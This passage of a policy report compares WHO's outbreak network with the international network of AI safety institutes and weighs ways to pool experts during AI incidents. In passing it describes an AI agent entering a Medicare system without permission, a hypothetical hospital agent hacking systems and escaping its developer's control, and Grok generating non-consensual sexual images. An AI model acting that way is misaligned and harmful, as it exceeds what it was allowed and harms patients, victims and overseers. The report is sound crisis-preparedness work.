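The laboratories with access to patients shared samples, so several teams could examine material from the same person with different methods. This mattered because the early findings conflicted. Some teams had found signs of a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles, while Chinese scientists had suspected chlamydia, a type of bacteria. In the second half of March, scientists in Hong Kong, the United States and Germany found a new coronavirus.

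A team in Rotterdam infected macaques with the coronavirus found in patients to test whether it caused their illness, and the animals developed a similar disease. On 16 April, 30 days after the group began work, WHO announced that the new virus was the cause.

The laboratories handled credit by keeping one another's unpublished results confidential and letting each team publish its own discoveries. Papers from Hong Kong, American and German teams appeared in medical journals in April, and the whole group published a joint account in *The Lancet* in May. Competition continued, as institutions in Hong Kong, the United States and Canada applied for patents related to the virus, which raised the question of who would control tests and vaccines based on shared work.

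At the same time, GOARN was sending experts into the field. Salmon and Effler record 78 deployments to China, Singapore and Viet Nam for SARS, 56 of them from outside WHO's Western Pacific region. By 5 July, when WHO declared the outbreak contained, about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts did the most to stop the outbreak, but doctors needed to know the cause to develop a reliable test.

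The AI institutes could copy much of this method. If the hospital agent ran on a downloadable model, several institutes could examine the same records and compare findings every few hours, and one could then try to reproduce the behaviour in a sealed environment. Like the Rotterdam experiment, this test would show whether a suspected cause produced the effect. The test would be much harder if the model ran on a developer's servers, because an institute with access to a private model cannot pass on a copy the way a laboratory can grow a virus from a sample and send some to a colleague.

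### What went wrong in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 showed how little a lending scheme can do when the organisation that runs it reacts slowly. The outbreak probably began in Guinea in December 2013. WHO announced it on 23 March 2014, and the first foreign specialists arrived within days. In the spring, cases in Guinea seemed to fall, and some of the specialists went home while the virus was spreading in Sierra Leone and Liberia.

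On 21 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first announcement. More than 28,000 people caught the disease and over 11,000 died.

WHO asked an independent panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, to review the response. The panel reported in July 2015 that WHO had neither the capacity nor the working culture to run a full emergency response. It considered the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and could not establish why warnings from about May to July had not led to an adequate response. It found that WHO had been slow to involve the wider humanitarian system.

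A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reached similar conclusions that November. It partly blamed governments, including leaders in the region who played down the outbreak for fear of panic and economic harm. The reviewers linked the lack of experts to cuts in WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises, which had fallen from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. The cuts left fewer people to judge the warnings and organise help.

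GOARN was also too small and too specialised for much of the work. It mostly lends epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and other specialists for a few weeks, whereas the three countries needed thousands of nurses, burial workers and contact tracers for more than a year. An AI crisis could pose the same problem if it required technicians to clean up computers in hundreds of hospitals. Borrowed model testers could tell those technicians what to look for, but could not replace them.

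After the reviews, WHO created a single emergencies programme and a contingency fund that it could spend immediately. The AI institutes have no common budget. Even a small shared fund would save officials from having to decide, on the first day of a crisis, who pays for plane tickets or computing time.

### GOARN after the cuts

WHO has much less money than it had a few years ago. The United States left WHO in January 2026. Its remaining members had already approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than originally proposed. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany, another major donor, plans further cuts to global health and crisis preparedness.

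GOARN had just over 310 member institutions at the end of 2024 and has grown since. Partners pay their own experts' salaries, so using these experts costs WHO less than hiring them. But having more partners does not mean that more experts are free to travel. Between January and early September 2026, partners in the Western Pacific, who make up about a quarter of the network, supported nine experts on six missions.

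The 2026 Ebola outbreak has been a harsh test of the network. This time WHO declared an international emergency on 16 May, the day after the Congolese government announced the outbreak. WHO (2026) reports that it and the health ministry sent more than 35 experts and first responders early on. The British government's *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team deploys* announced a team of seven specialists after formal requests through GOARN. Six would travel and the seventh, a data modelling expert, would work remotely.

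Other help went by different routes. ECDC (2026), the EU's disease agency, sent its first expert to the headquarters of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, while it discussed further deployments with GOARN. The United States had lost much of the relevant expertise when it dissolved its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, according to KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?*

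The fast start was not enough. CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reports that in July WHO had less than half the money it needed for the response. In September, The Express Tribune's *WHO faces staff shortage* (2026) described shortages of trained staff, partner organisations and funding. By 17 November there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). More money and staff might not have ended the outbreak, because WHO called worsening insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response and this form of Ebola has no approved vaccine. But the contrast with 2014 suggests that an early declaration achieves little without people and money to follow it up.

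### Where the comparison breaks down

*Make science evolve into a One Health approach*, a white paper on disease threats, describes GOARN as a bargain in which WHO relies on the partners for response teams and they rely on WHO for leadership, information, logistics and security. The AI network has no equivalent of WHO to support its members in these ways.

| | GOARN | The AI network |
|---|---|---|
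| Host | WHO, with a support team in Geneva and six regional offices | Britain, as coordinator of work on testing methods |
| Governance | A 21-member steering committee | Consensus or opting in |
| Duty to warn others | Governments must notify WHO | None |
| Pool | More than 390 institutions | Ten members, some with few testers of their own |
| What an expert must be able to reach | Patients, samples and health records | Models and logs, often in a private company's hands |
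| Who can let them in | Usually the affected country | Often a developer in another country |

The last two rows are probably the most important. When a health ministry asks for help, it can usually open its hospitals and laboratories to visiting experts. But an Australian minister who asks for help with an agent built on an American company's model cannot give anyone access to that model.

A British coordinator would also have a conflict that WHO's staff in Geneva mostly avoid. If an incident hit Britain, the people organising help for others would be needed at home. UK AISI was distracted in this way after its own accident in July.

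GOARN also has trouble when many countries need help at once. It works best when an outbreak is local and most partners can spare people. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, and *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Parry, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pandemic challenged the mechanism for sending experts. The AI institutes would face the same difficulty if a widely used model had a flaw.

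Distance is less of an obstacle for AI institutes than for outbreak responders. An epidemiologist often has to visit a village to find out who met whom, but a tester can read an agent's records from another continent if the owner allows it. The British data modeller who supported the Ebola response remotely is therefore a better example for AI work than the colleagues who flew to Congo.

### What the institutes could copy without a treaty

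| Feature | Possible without a treaty? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Roster of experts | Yes | Each institute names a few people, their skills and their clearances |
| Standard terms | Yes | Governments agree once on pay, travel, insurance and command |
| Training | Yes | Those people learn the partners' software and rules in advance |
| Exercises | Yes | Members practise with an unexpected problem and a short deadline |
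| Shared mission reports | Yes | Members agree what the host may remove |
| Host with an emergency fund | Yes, if members pay | A few permanent staff and a small common budget |
| Duty on governments to warn one another | Only as a political promise | A treaty to make it binding |
| Right to warn others if the affected country objects | Hardly | Advance consent from every government |
| Access to a foreign developer's model | Only if the developer agrees | National laws or a treaty to compel it |

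The features in the first five rows require little staff time. If an institute with 25 staff lent one person for five weeks a year, it would give up about 0.4% of its annual staff time. Ten members doing the same would provide 50 weeks of specialist work. But the lender may need that person at the same time as the borrower. GOARN has not solved this problem either, since its partners choose whether to answer each request, but it has hundreds of partners and can usually hope that one will agree to help.

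Several governments already know how such terms work. Salmon and Effler list 408 GOARN deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific. Institutions in seven countries that belong to the AI network (Australia, Japan, the United States, Singapore, France, Britain and Canada) supplied 263 of them, or 64%. Those countries' health agencies could tell the AI institutes which clauses caused trouble, though lending AI specialists also raises questions of clearance and developer consent that rarely come up in an outbreak.

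A promise to warn partners would be weaker than the health regulations but still worth making. No treaty covered SARS, but the laboratories studying it shared results daily because each wanted the answer. AI institutes would have a similar incentive if an agent were loose in several countries. They would have less reason to report an embarrassing accident of their own, so a binding duty would make the most difference there.

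The two networks may also need to work together. At a meeting in Korea in September 2026, GOARN's Western Pacific partners chose cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure, including healthcare networks, as one of three areas to strengthen. GOARN admits not-for-profit institutions that can help in public health emergencies, and an AI agent stealing passwords from hospitals could well cause one. An AI institute might therefore be able to join GOARN, or at least give its support team a contact.

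## Proposals to agree in advance which institute does what

The AI institutes have not agreed in advance who would ask for help, who would pay and who would give the orders in a crisis, as GOARN's partners have for outbreaks. Outside researchers have proposed several such agreements since 2024, from an informal split of subjects among the institutes to binding deadlines for sharing data, but no government appears to have adopted one.

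### Specialists and a secretariat

The earliest proposal is for each institute to specialise. The nonprofit The Future Society made it in *Safer together*, a summary of its report on the network, posted on the OECD's AI policy website just before the network's first meeting in November 2024. The post suggested that some institutes could focus on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluations, so that they would compete less for the same few experts. It also warned that relying on partners in critical areas "could be highly costly", because a political quarrel might end the cooperation. Britain's loss of access to American models in 2026 shows that this can happen even between close allies.

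Someone would have to keep track of which institute specialises in what. *Safer together* compares a secretariat that rotates among members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD. The network has since made Britain its coordinator, which is closest to the second option, but only for work on testing methods. An international organisation could keep working if the coordinating country were in trouble, but its procedures might slow the response to a new risk.

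### The Grok images and a 48-hour deadline

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including of children. Users uploaded photographs and told Grok to undress the people in them. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes how governments reacted separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts Grok. The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop. The company then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal.

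Just Security proposed a standing rapid response network of AI institutes that would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Separate agreements between governments would require each to respond to a partner's warning as far as its own laws allowed, and would set a minimum response that all could manage. The proposed members include India and China, which are not in the current network, but leave out three of its current members, Australia, Kenya and Korea.

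The Grok case is weak evidence for pooling technical staff. Anyone could see the images, and the main governments reacted within days. They lacked common laws and the power to act outside their own borders, and sharing data faster would not have provided either. The institutes could still have usefully worked together to check, from accounts in each country, whether xAI's blocks worked.

The deadline would have made slightly more difference to the Medicare breach. Australia's institute heard about the breach around 19 September 2026, so under a 48-hour rule its partners would have heard by about 21 September, three days before the Australian public did. The rule would not have shortened the delay at OpenAI.

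A deadline also needs a rule for which incidents trigger it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, with three possible outcomes: "escalate", "alert" and "discard". The first two criteria remove incidents that AI did not help to cause or that fall outside the scheme. The third escalates an incident at once, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights have been taken, or if the developer has lost control of it. Other incidents escalate only if they reach level 4 on a severity scale and are spreading across borders. Near misses that reveal a wider risk, and less severe incidents that matter to other countries, lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

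The hypothetical hospital case would escalate immediately if the developer could not stop its agent. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. OpenAI's agent entered a system without permission, but officials could argue for days about whether that counts as loss of control. The breach would probably have qualified for an alert, which would have been enough to inform the other institutes.

### Crisis roles and allied response teams

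In March 2026 the London think tank Chatham House published a more ambitious plan, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). It argues that rivalry between governments makes binding cooperation on AI almost impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so governments should prepare now for the short period after a crisis when agreement becomes possible.

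Wilkinson and colleagues would give each institute a formal, funded role in responding to crises and place its staff close to political leaders. Each government would decide in advance which conditions activate its emergency powers, and courts and parliaments would supervise how it used them. The network would host rapid-response teams of technical experts, who would diagnose the threat, help contain it and coordinate the countries' responses. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this more realistic than creating a new international organisation, and think it would be most feasible to start among allies that already trust one another and share intelligence.

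Much of the plan is based on three earlier crises. After the financial crash of 2008, governments could build on existing institutions and experts, and Britain's response to WannaCry drew on its cyber agency's technical authority. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The plan also draws on environmental diplomacy, where American officials had a full draft of a deal to phase down certain refrigerant gases years before countries agreed on one in 2016. The institutes could similarly prepare an agreement on lending staff and leave only the date and names blank.

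Starting with allies would let the first teams assemble faster, but it would exclude most pairs of institutes in the network. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for countries with less capacity, which would need funding but might help Kenya. They also expect institutes to compete with other national authorities for the role. That seems likely, since cyber and intelligence agencies handled the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 in public without the institutes.

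A formal role could also make developers less willing to show unreleased models to an institute they now see as a friendly adviser, since its findings could trigger a shutdown. A government could reduce this problem by having the institute do the analysis and leaving any shutdown order to a minister or regulator.

### Plans that everyone can compare

Each institute could also write its own plan and show it to the others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that organisations planning separately may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority that would publish a set of emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which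 resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps, and could share the scenarios widely while restricting access to the plans.

Mengesha proposes rewarding organisations for good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and making them forfeit a bond if they fail to act as promised. Governments are unlikely to post bonds with one another, but each institute could still write a one-page plan for the first 24 hours of the hospital case. If six institutes planned to test the developer's fix and none planned to read the agent's records, they would find out before a crisis.

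The Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a British research programme, ran a pilot in summer 2026 to find out what governments would need to be able to do across many different AI crises, an approach defence planners call capability-based planning. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) prefer this to preparing for whichever risk looks most likely. Britain, for example, had influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

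The researchers considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to match the eight possible combinations. They did this to avoid the bias of an older American list, in which 12 of 15 emergency scenarios concerned terrorism.

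The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. With 28 scenarios, each rater would have to do this 1,820 times to complete the assessment. The researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. They describe the results as illustrative.

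Subject to that caution, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government missing one might fail even if it had the rest. International joint action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team tried. The exception was a strategy that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. If those figures hold in a larger study, cooperation among institutes would help in most crises but would seldom be enough to end one.

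Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check which companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Allies could also share crisis scenarios with little concern about secrecy, because they describe possible threats and contain no intelligence.

### What ministers and leaders promised

Leaders made several public statements about AI incidents in autumn 2026, beginning with a joint call on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to make sure that countries in every region "have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This comes close to pooling expertise, but the call does not specify who must provide it or by when. The United States, China, Britain,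 France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his counterparts in the G7 group of large economies on 22 September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries four days earlier. The report mentions no agreement from any of these countries, and a board that tests models before release would not necessarily help after an incident.

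At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared way of reporting one. Both were invited speakers and could not make commitments for any government.

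Two later statements took up the same ideas.

| Statement (2026) | Network members involved | On incidents | Promise to send help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call, 21 September | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya and Singapore among the first signatories | Shared reporting and access to expertise | None |
| G7 talks, 22 September | Canada made the proposal | A board to evaluate models before release | None reported |
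| G7 chair's statement, 20 October | Canada, EU, France, Japan, UK and US attended | Coordinated information sharing | None reported |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Canada, France, Japan and UK signed | Information sharing and early warning | None |

According to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the G7 chair's October statement raised the option of a high-level group for serious and fast-moving AI developments. The G7 already handles such matters through four separate groups for digital policy, cyber security, finance and foreign affairs, and the ministers did not decide to create the new group. Korea and Kenya joined the online meeting only for a discussion about protecting young people.

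Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the November text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to sharing information and early warnings, and the companies promised to be able to shut down models within their control. However, they only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them work together in an incident. They mentioned the AI institutes' network for its work on comparable evaluations but gave it no emergency role.

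None of these statements commits anyone to mutual aid. The United States, which has the closest access to the leading developers, signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration when they came out.

### Four ways to divide an analysis

Even if institutes firmly promised to help, they would still have to decide how to divide the work. In past joint tests, one institute led on each subject. A crisis team could divide its work by subject too, or by language, stage or time of day.

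| Division | Main advantage | Main weakness | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | Experts work on what they know | A new problem may fit no category | One institute studies the hacking, another the leaked data |
| By language | Native speakers catch what automated judges miss | Useful only if the language matters | Kenyan staff read the agent's messages in Kiswahili |
| By stage | Each team needs only some of the material | A late team delays the next | One reads the records, one repeats the attack, one tests the fix |
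| By time zone | Work continues overnight | Details get lost at each handover | London passes its notes to Ottawa, then Canberra |

Dividing work by time zone suits this network unusually well. In December, when the working day starts at 9 a.m. in Canberra, it is 5 p.m. in Washington and Ottawa. Singapore's working day is still under way when Canberra's ends, and London's starts as Singapore's ends. The Australian, Singaporean, British and American institutes could therefore cover all 24 hours without a night shift, and Canada's could take the North American turn if the United States declined. If each handover took an hour, the four institutes would spend four hours a day on handovers.

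In 2026 the French institute advised starting from the decision that the analysis must inform, which helps in choosing among these ways of dividing the work. In the hospital case, a minister has to decide by morning whether to disconnect the hospitals. That decision depends on whether the agent can get through their defences and whether the fix stops it, so those questions should go to the teams that already have the model and the records. A partner that needs two days to get ready can study whether rival models would behave the same way, because that matters for next week's warnings.

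Governments may also face different decisions. A British minister may be considering whether to disconnect hospitals while a Kenyan minister is deciding whether to warn patients about fraudulent messages. A shared analysis could be very useful to the British minister but of little use to the Kenyan one. Each government should therefore say what it has to decide before the institutes divide the work.

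### When pooling saves time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analysis takes 480 person-hours. Ten people at one institute, each working 12 hours a day, would finish in four days. Thirty people from four institutes, working the same hours, would finish in 1.6 days if duplication added 20% to the work. Pooling would then be faster only if access, clearance and briefing took less than 2.4 days.

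In general, let W be the hours of work, h the hours each person works per day, n the staff of one institute, N the staff of the whole group and d the share of work duplicated. Pooling saves time if the setup, in days, is shorter than

(W/h) × (1/n − (1 + d)/N).

| Change to the example | One institute | Four institutes, without setup | Setup must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 1.6 days | 2.4 days |
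| Half the work duplicated | 4 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| All of it done twice | 4 days | 2.7 days | 1.3 days |
| One extra day to reconcile results | 4 days | 2.6 days | 1.4 days |
| Only 15 people in the group | 4 days | 3.2 days | 0.8 days |
| A task of 120 hours | 1 day | 0.4 days | 0.6 days |
| A task of 2,400 hours | 20 days | 8 days | 12 days |

Whether partners can save time depends most on the size of the task. If only 120 of the 480 hours of work concern the minister's decision, the first institute can answer in a day, and partners can speed that up only if they are ready within about 14 hours. For a task of 2,400 hours, such as searching years of old tests for similar behaviour, partners could spend more than a week on paperwork and still save time.

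If the partners had to wait 17 days for the model before starting, as UK AISI did at least in 2026, the group would finish after 18.6 days, more than two weeks later than one institute with access working alone. Pooling would then save time only on tasks of more than 3,400 person-hours, which would take the first institute over four weeks by itself.

The example assumes that nobody starts until everyone is ready. In practice, the first institute would begin at once and the others would join later. If the other 20 people arrived after 2.4 days, the first ten would already have done 288 hours, and the whole group would finish the rest after about 3.04 days in total. If they arrived after 17 days, the work would already be finished. Partners can therefore save some time even if they miss the 2.4-day limit, provided they arrive well before the work is done and briefing them does not take up too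 many of the original team.

These sums also assume that all the work can be divided. Some steps have to wait for others, since nobody can test a fix before the developer has written it. People working 12-hour days also get tired and make mistakes. The real gains from pooling would probably be smaller than the table suggests.

### Duplication, absence and distrust

Dividing the work with no overlap would remove some useful checks, such as the overlapping tests that gave conflicting British and American results on hacking in 2024, or the SARS laboratories' use of different methods on the same patients' samples. But the table of setup times shows that the institutes would have time to do the whole analysis twice if setup took less than 1.3 days. If it took longer, they could repeat only the part the decision depends on.

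A specialist institute may also be unavailable when needed. UK AISI paused most of its evaluations for about nine weeks in 2026, and a network that relied on it for every question about hacking would have had to wait or find someone else. The network could guard against this by naming a lead and a backup for each task. If each were free 80% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would be free 96% of the time. That figure would be lower in a crisis that hit both countries, so the backup should preferably be in another region.

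The institutes' past work suggests a possible arrangement for the hospital case. No government has agreed to it.

| Task | Lead | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how well the agent can hack | UK | Australia | Both ran cyber tests in the 2025 agent exercise |
| Try the same task on rival models | Singapore | Korea | Their separate tests ranked three models in the same order |
| Try to defeat the fix | US | UK | Both have got past developers' safeguards |
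| Read messages in Kiswahili | Kenya | None obvious | Automated judges were unreliable in the language |

Britain appears twice in the table, so another accident in London would remove one lead and one backup at once. The Kenyan staff would also be hard to replace. Backups need to practise, because an institute that has never run the lead's tests would spend the first day learning them. They also need access to the model, without which they could not run the tests at all.

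Finally, a government may not trust another country's finding. American officials might suspect a foreign institute of exaggerating the danger of an American product, and other governments might suspect US CAISI of playing it down. *Safer together* suggested that institutes could recognise one another's evaluations, so that a model tested by one would be credible to all. This would suit planned tests, but a minister who has to disconnect hospitals will want someone in their own country to vouch for the result.

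Checking a sample of transcripts would take far less time than repeating the analysis. If the lead had wrongly scored one transcript in ten, a partner who read 30 chosen at random would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Reading them would take two and a half hours, at five minutes each. The lead would need permission to share the transcripts, which the developer could give in advance. Checking a sample would not reveal a badly designed test, so the partner should also read the instructions the agent received. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and public statements about what caused a crisis. Two institutes could agree on these more easily if they had already read the same evidence.
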